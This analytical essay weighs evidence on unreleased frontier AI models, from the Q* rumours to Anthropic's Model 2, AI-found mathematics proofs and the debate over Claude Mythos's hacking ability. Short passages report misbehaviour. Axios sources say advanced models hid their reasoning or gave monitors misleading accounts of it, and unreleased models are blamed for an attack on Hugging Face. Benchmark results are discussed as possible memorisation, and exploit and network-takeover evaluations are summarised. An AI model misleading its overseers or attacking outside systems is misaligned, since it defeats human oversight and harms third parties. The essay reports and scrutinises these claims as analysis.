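In November 2023, just after OpenAI dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several of the company's researchers had written to the board to warn of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Staff called the project Q*. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted someone who denied that the board had received one. The system reportedly solved mathematics problems at grade-school level. Outsiders guessed from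 its name that OpenAI had combined Q-learning, an old form of reinforcement learning, with the search algorithm A*.

Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak", which more or less confirmed that the project existed. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and the press later identified o1 as the result. The researchers had good reason to be excited about school mathematics, since the same line of work led to a large jump ten months later. But o1 was no threat to humanity, and OpenAI has published nothing showing that the model uses A*.

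In late April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different models. The evidence about it, which Landymore describes in *Mystery Deepens as Super Powerful AI Appears, Then Disappears*, was mostly a few days of informal testing. Users found that the model was about as good as GPT-4, perhaps better, and could solve some mathematics problems that other models could not. Altman posted that he had a soft spot for gpt2. The site then withdrew the model, citing high traffic, and confirmed only that it had tested new models for developers before. About two weeks after the model appeared, on 13 May, OpenAI released GPT-4o, and one of its researchers said the company had been testing a version on the site under a similar name. The users had judged the model's ability fairly well. GPT-4o's pretraining loss was in the same range as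 GPT-4 Turbo's, according to OpenAI's later figures.

In January 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* proposed the most elaborate theory, that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it private because it was worth more for training smaller models than as a product. The author called this pure speculation and relied entirely on public clues. The main clue was SemiAnalysis's claim, described earlier, that Anthropic had used the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic found the gain from Opus too small for a model of its size and cost.

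The essay then extended the idea to OpenAI. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, while reports put the original GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion. The Algorithmic Bridge reasoned that if smaller models were beating a larger one, they might have learned from a still larger model that nobody had seen. Erdil had instead suggested that OpenAI overtrained its small models, meaning that it used more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute, to get models that are cheap to run. The shrinking size of models is therefore weak evidence of a hidden larger model.

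Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Claude part of the theory in an essay on export controls. He wrote that, contrary to some rumours, no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He dated Sonnet's training to 9 to 12 months before the essay, which fits the version released in June 2024. His denial may therefore not cover the improved version released in October, which the rumour was mainly about. Still, he was plainly answering the rumour, and his statement is better evidence than SemiAnalysis's unnamed sources. Anthropic probably did train the missing Opus, but nobody has shown that it was used to train Sonnet.

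The theory was right that OpenAI was privately preparing a larger model, but wrong about the model's name, its abilities and the company's plans for it. The model was GPT-4.5, which disappointed customers.

In March 2026, an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, and many users mistook it for DeepSeek's long-awaited V4. Reuters noted that the model's stated training cut-off was May 2025, the same as that of DeepSeek's chatbot. About a week later, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi said that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. The matching date was weak evidence because many developers collect text up to similar dates and the cut-offs that models state are often wrong, as Grok 4's was in Pęzik and colleagues' tests.

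### How far internal models are ahead

Developers always have models that the public cannot use yet, if only because testing takes time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company said it spent six months of that time making the model safer. When ChatGPT impressed its first users in November 2022, it ran on GPT-3.5, although OpenAI had already had the much better GPT-4 for about three months.

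In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduces Sam Altman's statement that the model used "new research techniques" and that OpenAI would not release anything with that level of ability for many months. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-5, while keeping private a model that it had already announced and that was better at competition mathematics.

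The table gives the delay for each case with usable dates.

| System | Existed by | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, training finished | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Q*, later o1 | November 2023, press reports | September 2024 | About 10 months, for the project rather than one model |
| o3 | December 2024, announced | April 2025 | About 4 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025, announced | Not identified with any product | "Many months", according to Altman |
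| Anthropic's Model 2 | Mid-July 2026 | None planned | Over 4 months by late November |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026, announced | None by late November | Over 2 months |

Apart from GPT-4's, these delays are minimums, because a model exists for some time before anyone outside hears of it.

A long delay does not necessarily mean a large lead in capability. Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, is the best case for measuring the lead. In a statement to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news article, repeats scores on Anthropic's capability index that a user called prinz had posted. The posted scores were 161.29 for Mythos 5, Anthropic's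 top model at the time, and 162.79 for Model 2. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, the 1.5-point lead equals about 40 days of progress.

The risk report's wording is consistent with such a small lead. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes it as describing Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. 凤凰网 reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of real research tasks at Anthropic, eight points above Mythos Preview, while the company's own researchers scored 85%.

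Yet the same article's headline compares Model 2 to a privately hoarded nuclear weapon. Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* says Anthropic considered the model too powerful to release, but the company gave Axios a different reason. Xataka also reports that Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2, because it had no plans to release it. Outsiders may therefore know less about a withheld model's abilities even when its developer discloses that it exists.

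A change in the release delay can produce a jump by itself. If a laboratory improves at a steady pace and always releases its models seven months late, the public sees the same steady pace. If the laboratory then cuts the delay to one month over a quarter, its customers see nine months of progress in three. Conversely, a laboratory that starts holding models back for longer can be speeding up internally while its products seem to improve more slowly.

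### The mathematics results of 2026

The strongest public evidence of what unreleased models can do comes from mathematics, because other people can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes the solution to an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing five days earlier. The work took about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

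OpenAI's result concerns a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Under the official prize statement, a breakdown with a suitably smooth force counts as a solution, so the outside force is not a reason to dismiss the claim. By 20 November, mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it, according to an AFP report in Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

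The second release, on 6 October, was much larger and less uniform. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions included a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture in the special case of CM abelian varieties, a class of geometric objects. Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

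Less than 24 hours later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it soon revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* also cites a company representative who told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. The 17 changed manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is a poor estimate of the true error rate because OpenAI found these problems itself within days, before most specialists had finished reading.

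News reports disagreed about how much outside support OpenAI's math results had. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes them as confirmed by OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them, which fits its role of advising on how to publish. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is for computers to solve some problems even approximately.

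On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (an input at which the function equals zero) either is a negative even integer or has real part 1/2. If θ is the largest real part of any zero, the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate by roughly x^θ, ignoring logarithmic factors. For x = 10^24, a θ of 1/2 allows an error of around 10^12. OpenAI's October manuscripts include a weaker claim, that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which would allow an error of around 10^21.

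Alpöge published only Lean code, about 17 million lines. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said a machine-written draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he did not yet fully understand the parts Claude had worked out. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers compiled the code without errors and used two independent tools to confirm that its main theorem matched that statement exactly. They then ran the exported proof through several separately written checkers, in case the official one had a fault.

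unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also checked all 175,187 modules and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The verified code covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for one important family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all the functions to which mathematicians sometimes extend the name. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

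| Claim | Status in the latest reports |
|---|---|
| Breakdown of the forced Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI) | Formalised by OpenAI; mathematicians think it correct but have not finished vetting it |
| The 722 manuscripts as a whole (OpenAI) | About half published without full verification; 3 withdrawn, 14 revised |
| Unique Games Conjecture; free group factor problem; four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture (OpenAI) | Claimed; no independent confirmation reported in October |
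| Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties (OpenAI) | Claimed, outside the standard procedure; no independent confirmation reported in October |
| No zeta zeros with real part above 7/8 (OpenAI) | The statement follows from the verified Riemann proof; OpenAI's own argument needs a separate check |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Lean proof independently verified; not yet accepted for the prize |
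| Generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions (Alpöge and Claude) | Lean proof independently verified |

A verified proof does not show how the model found it. Sutherland told Scientific American, as quoted by Engadget, that people should treat OpenAI's claims about single agents solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can run the model. For the Riemann proof, even the model's identity is uncertain. Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mills (2026) describes it as an unreleased "research" version in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

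### The Axios report of November 2026

More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills for her article, which Axios published on 24 November. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought these models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to use future models only internally, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Researchers also told her that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for human monitors.

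OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they have stronger private models, so the existence of such models is not in doubt. Neither company disputes the claim in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The claim "far more powerful" is harder to assess because the article gives no test scores, and people alarmed about a model are more likely than their colleagues to speak to a reporter. In August, Anthropic's best disclosed internal model was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5, though the company has finished stronger ones since. OpenAI's unreleased base model, with a reported pretraining loss of 0.732, is two to four months ahead of GPT-6.2's base model at the 2026 rate of progress.

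Both descriptions could be accurate. In 2026, models improved a great deal in a few months, and a modest lead in general ability can determine whether a model completes a long proof or fails. An employee who watched a model solve problems that no earlier model had solved would naturally call it far more powerful, even if it scored only a few points higher on an index.

### Whether any case shows a hidden method

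These cases show that laboratories hold models back and sometimes keep them secret. To prove that a laboratory has a hidden method of a new kind, someone would have to show that known techniques could not produce the same gain with the same compute and data, and that most of the gain disappears without the new method.

Q* comes closest to being a hidden new system. OpenAI worked on it privately for about ten months after the leak, and it did produce a jump in capability. But it was not a new kind of method, given that it built on published research and DeepSeek quickly followed o1 with a similar model.

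The olympiad model is another candidate, since Altman credited new research techniques. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, described the advance as progress in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more computation per answer. Google DeepMind announced its own gold-medal result two days after OpenAI's. In November 2025 DeepSeek released an open model, DeepSeekMath-V2, published its method, and said the model had also reached gold level on the same problems. Two other companies therefore reached the same level within about four months of OpenAI, whatever techniques it had discovered.

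The mathematics results of 2026 are more surprising. OpenAI said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The Riemann proof also came sooner than some forecasters expected. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some had thought the hypothesis would stand until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that humans and AI might prove it by 2050.

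But a wrong forecast does not show what caused the surprise. Part of the rise in OpenAI's count may come from asking more questions. Free Press Journal reports that the company expanded its tests on open problems after its existing mathematics benchmarks saturated. The model produced publishable results on about 9% of roughly 4,000 problems. A model that succeeded on 1% would have solved about 40. That would have been sensational a year earlier, but nobody would have known unless someone had posed the problems. Running an earlier model on the same list with the same budget would show how much of the gain comes from new ability.

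The Riemann proof also had precursors. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem. OpenAI claimed its weaker result about the zeros in October. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Alpöge says he steered the research towards a promising approach before Claude took the crucial steps. Two companies were advancing on the same problem over several months, which looks more like fast general progress than a single secret at one of them.

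Humans may also have been closer to a proof than the forecasts implied. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he did not think any human was about to find Alpöge's proof. But on the same day, Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof by a different route, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. A news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* says his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, found it credible and without major gaps. If Masullo's argument holds up, the problem was within reach of existing ideas.

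Mills's sources do not provide the missing evidence of a hidden method. Her article singles out reinforcement learning as a driver of the recent gains, but every major developer uses it. The models she describes as showing less of their reasoning could have a new design that reasons without words, or they could be ordinary models that have become good enough to do more of the work before they write anything.

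### The argument from an unexplained bend

Some forecasters infer a hidden breakthrough from the trend in METR's time-horizon measurements. The time horizon of OpenAI's models grew only from about 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 9 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024, whereas doubling every seven months would have brought it to 20 minutes. Growth then became much faster. They conclude that a laboratory may have made a discovery it did not publish, because base models had nearly stalled and no published discovery seems large enough to explain the change.

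The argument has some force, because it would have been correct in early 2024, when OpenAI was privately working on the method behind o1. But that work was not visible in the public trend at the time. Trends like METR's consist mainly of models that outsiders can test, so a method that a laboratory uses only in private cannot bend them. The bend appeared once OpenAI released o1, and by then the company had announced that it was using large-scale reinforcement learning. A hidden method can explain a bend in the public trend only if it is used in models on sale, or in private models that help to make them. Rivals can study the models on sale and try to reproduce the gain.

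The inference also treats everything outsiders cannot explain as one thing. Developers keep their training compute, data and many small improvements private, so a large unexplained remainder is normal. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden breakthrough occurred in a given period. A breakthrough would produce a visible bend 80% of the time, and ordinary causes would produce one 30% of the time. After seeing a bend, the observer should put the chance of a breakthrough at

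0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 23%

The bend more than doubles the probability, but ordinary causes remain much more likely. These numbers are invented, and the answer depends mainly on how often ordinary causes produce bends. The assumed rate of 30% may be too low after two years that brought reinforcement learning, larger training runs and AI-assisted research. Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 is the hardest case to settle this way because the company removed the most informative evidence from METR's public review. The missing pages could contain a new kind of method or ordinary figures on compute and efficiency.

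### What would expose an undisclosed system

Leaks have the best record of revealing undisclosed systems. The press learned of Q* ten months before o1 was released, and a stray identifier revealed the base of Cursor's Composer 2 within hours. Leaks usually reveal that a system exists and what its developers call it, but not how it works.

The more people know a secret, the sooner it is likely to get out. If each of n people has an independent chance q of revealing it in a year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is (1 − q)^n. With q at 1%, that chance is 82% for 20 people and less than 1% for 500. People at one company do not act independently, since they sign the same agreements and talk to each other, so the real difference is probably smaller. Even so, a large model that hundreds of employees use every day is much harder to hide than a training technique known to one team.

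Incidents can force a company to disclose an unreleased system. Mills attributes the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to unreleased models, and OpenAI had to acknowledge its part. Outsiders can learn about a model this way only if something goes wrong outside the company, not if the model stays contained.

Compute accounting works best for very large training runs. An analyst estimates a company's total computing capacity, subtracts what it needs for customers, experiments and known models, and checks whether the rest would be enough for another run. The estimates given earlier for OpenAI in early 2025 leave roughly 280,000 chips that were not serving users. That is nearly three times the most that GPT-4.5 had needed, so OpenAI could have fitted in another run of that size. If the work could be divided perfectly, those chips could also have repeated the pretraining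 of DeepSeek's V3 in about ten hours and the further training of R1 in about half an hour. An analyst might therefore notice a run of GPT-4.5's size, but never new post-training on an old base model.

Some companies disclose internal models under their own rules. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic explains that it publishes a system card with each release, while the Risk Report assesses its AI systems as a whole under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The August edition revealed Model 2, as well as Model 1, which Mowshowitz describes as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic published that edition on 14 August but covered only the period to 15 July. A month's lag is short for corporate reporting, but at Anthropic's old pace the company's index would rise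 about 1.1 points in that time, which is most of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5.

Legal duties to disclose are newer and mostly do not require developers to inform the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests. It requires a public report only when a developer makes a new model available to others, so state officials could know about a powerful internal model months before the public does.

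The European Union's AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or after they learn that it will. But the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, so it is doubtful whether the duty covers a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

Neither law makes a developer publish its training techniques. A regulator could learn that a model exists, how dangerous its developer thinks it is and what has gone wrong with it, and still not know whether a new method produced it. Unless an employee or an outside evaluator reveals the method, the public has to wait for a rival to match the result and explain how, as DeepSeek did after o1.

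## Publicity and commercial motive

No law makes developers publish their training methods, so most of what the public hears about a new model comes from the company that sells it. That company can make a jump in capability look larger without publishing any false numbers. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that people should read release documents as advertising aimed at customers and investors, while accepting that much in them may be true.

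A company can make a new model look better by choosing which test results to publicise. Suppose it compares the new model with an equally good older one on 20 benchmarks, and the difference in scores on each benchmark varies by chance with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The new model's largest lead will average 5.6 points. If the company leads its announcement with that benchmark, readers will think the new model is better than the old one when it is not.

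The apparent size of a jump depends just as much on the choice of baseline. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, 55 points more than the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the comparison published by R&D World, a trade publication, also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had scored 95.2%, so the gain for the industry was 2.4 points.

Companies also control when they announce a model, and can do so before outsiders are able to test it or months before anyone can buy it. When a company warns that a model is too dangerous to sell, it also signals to customers that the model is powerful.

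The early example is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. It held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the next nine months, and when it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the concern reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what would happen once anyone could generate text on demand.

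Critics often cite GPT-2 when a laboratory withholds a model, but the precedent is limited. OpenAI feared how people would behave, which it could only forecast, while Anthropic warned about what Mythos could do to software, which testers can check.

### The leak and the restricted release

In late March 2026 two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, found a draft announcement of Mythos in a publicly searchable data store. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that a default setting in Anthropic's publishing software had exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. In the drafts, Anthropic described the model as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", far ahead of any other at hacking, and very expensive to run. A spokesperson confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change".

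An exchange-traded fund of cybersecurity companies fell 4.5% on 27 March, according to The Indian Express. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and SentinelOne each lost about 6%, and Tenable lost 9%. Investors were reacting to a draft announcement, since no outsider had yet published a test of the model. The fall shows that they found the claim credible, but it is not evidence that the claim was correct. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public later in the year, so both had a strong reason to appear ahead.

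Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave access only to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. It called the programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes the restriction to the large increase in capabilities, especially in cybersecurity, and notes that the company's safety policy did not require it.

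The table gives some of the scores that R&D World collected, in percent.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 56.8 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
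| OSWorld (computer use) | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 | Not reported |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 83 | 67 | Not reported | Not reported |

Mythos led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks in the full list, but one of its best results, 93.9% on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, looks too good. *How good is Mythos?*, a statistical analysis published in May, cites OpenAI's finding that about 82 of those problems were flawed, many because their tests reject correct solutions. Even if Mythos solved all the other 418, it must also have passed at least 51 of the flawed ones. A model is more likely to do that if it has seen the expected answers in training. Anthropic denies that memorisation is the main explanation for the improvement.

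Anthropic's most striking claims concerned hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 had earlier turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. According to the system card, nearly every successful run relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos still did better than the older models.

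In a second experiment, which gave partial credit, Carlini and colleagues ran each model on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. Mythos produced 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, a little over twice the roughly 250 to 275 that Opus 4.6 produced. Mythos also reached the top step, complete control of the program, ten times. That was the only step Opus never reached, as one would expect if an attack requires several things to go right in a row.

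### The sceptics' case

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the most specific objections. According to the AI Now Institute's *‘Safety first’ puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she pointed out that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools and had not published false-positive rates, which measure how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. She added that restricting access prevented independent experts from checking the claims. In another remark, collected by the AI Now Institute, she called Mythos "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business".

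Anthropic published one figure about accuracy. It said it had identified thousands of additional serious vulnerabilities, and that outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The sampling error on that figure is only about four percentage points either way. Selection is a bigger problem, because Anthropic sorts its findings before people see them and sends the most severe ones for review. The sample therefore shows that the reports that passed the filter were good, but not how many bad ones the filter removed.

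*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, calls the published findings "a highlight reel". It cites research in which models that detected nearly every real flaw also reported plausible flaws in code that programmers had already repaired. Skilled people would still need to check the work of such a model.

Anthropic can partly answer this, because most of the published flaws are errors in how a program uses memory, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. In their work on the video software FFmpeg, Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives, and they found a flaw that automated testing tools had missed for 16 years. That flaw is indirect evidence that Mythos can do things older tools cannot, but a fair comparison would also count the flaws that those tools find and Mythos misses.

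Anthropic may also have limited access because it was short of computing capacity. In the leaked drafts, it said it needed to make the model much more efficient before any general release. On 4 April, three days before the announcement, it stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software. According to Anthropic's status page, cited by R&D World, its chat service was available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, with about 27 hours of interruptions. A company that cannot serve everyone benefits from citing danger as the reason for limiting access, but Anthropic may well have had both reasons.

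Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, accepted that Mythos was very good at programming but disputed its wider importance. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that the 50% success threshold in METR's time-horizon measure is low, and that recent gains probably came more from tools such as code interpreters than from scaling. His point about reliability is fair, but better tools cannot explain the Firefox or crash results if Anthropic compared the models under the same conditions. Carlini and colleagues say they used the same simple harness as in their earlier work on finding vulnerabilities.

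### Attempts to reproduce the findings with smaller models

Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos would fail if cheap public models could find the same flaws. The security company AISLE tested eight models on two of the published examples. All eight identified a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully identified the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, and one more earned partial credit. Commentators including Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cited the FreeBSD result against Anthropic.

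AISLE's experiment was much easier than the task Anthropic set Mythos. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a specialist in testing computer security, AISLE gave the models the relevant code and, in the OpenBSD case, a strong hint about which operation to examine. Anthropic gave Mythos a whole program and asked it to find a vulnerability. AISLE also asked the models to reason about attacks but not to build them. In a later article, AISLE reported rediscovering the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models and software that first narrowed the search, but it did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

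Another security company, Semgrep, ran a test closer to the original. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed to the exact function. AISLE's work shows that good software around a weak model can replace some of a strong model's ability, but not that the weak models were equally capable.

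Semgrep later published results less favorable to Mythos in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*. Of the flaws that Mythos reported, 80% were real, but it found only 13.9% of the known ones. An open model beat it on both measures at $4.29 a run. Semgrep acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. An AI judge graded Mythos, while a fixed matching rule graded the other models, and Semgrep ran Mythos inside a product that looks for many kinds of flaw.

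Tests on real software also gave mixed results. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, expected a long list from a Mythos scan. It found one minor vulnerability and about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. He called the publicity "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Curl is small, and people and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. In Firefox, a far more complicated program, Mythos accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that the developers fixed in April. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company in the Glasswing programme, ran the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories and called it "a real step forward".

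### Independent tests

The best evidence that the jump was not purely promotional comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

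The three complete runs are weak evidence on their own. If Mythos and Opus had been equally likely to finish, all three successes would still have gone to Mythos about one time in ten. Opus also came close, since its best attempt reached step 28. The average number of steps is more informative. If every step succeeds with probability p and the first failure ends the attempt, then

average steps completed = p × (1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

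An average of 16 steps corresponds to a p of about 95.3%, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%, so the failure rate per step roughly halved. This estimate is rough because the real steps differ in difficulty and the formula predicts more complete runs than AISI saw.

A later checkpoint of Mythos finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had failed every time. None of these results shows that the model can break into a well-defended company, because AISI's networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

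OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic's announcement and also completed the 32-step attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considers such abilities a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. The quick match makes it less likely that Mythos relied on a secret technique known only to Anthropic. OpenAI's decision to put GPT-5.5 on general sale also weakens the idea that Mythos was uniquely dangerous.

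Mythos outperformed GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into attacks. Mythos took full control with 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 with one or two. Different versions of Mythos also confused the debate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some testers had used an early checkpoint that was about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version from April. People who reached opposite verdicts may each have been right about the version they used.

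### Ahead of which trend

Mythos was about five months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's own models, but *How good is Mythos?* compared it with models from every company and found a much smaller lead. The paper estimated Mythos's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 160.35 using Epoch's usual benchmarks, about one month ahead of the trend, and at 161.5 after replacing SWE-bench Verified and adding other benchmarks, about two months ahead. Both estimates have wide uncertainty. In cybersecurity alone, the paper put Mythos less than a month ahead.

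Marcus also relied on a chart that placed Mythos near the industry's trend. A reader told Todd that this chart used the same data as Anthropic's, because its maker had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale. The two sides therefore agreed about how capable Mythos was but disagreed about what to compare it with. Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on Epoch's index, so Mythos gained five or six points in two months, compared with about 2.4 at the industry's usual pace. Part of that gain was catching up, because Opus had been slightly below the industry's trend.

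The lead may be smaller still, because the analysis dated Mythos from its announcement but other models from their general release, which makes Mythos look early. However, the cybersecurity estimate relied on tests of general hacking and known flaws, which do not measure the discovery of new ones, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its earlier trends, including one in which the length of tasks doubled every 4.7 months. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend.

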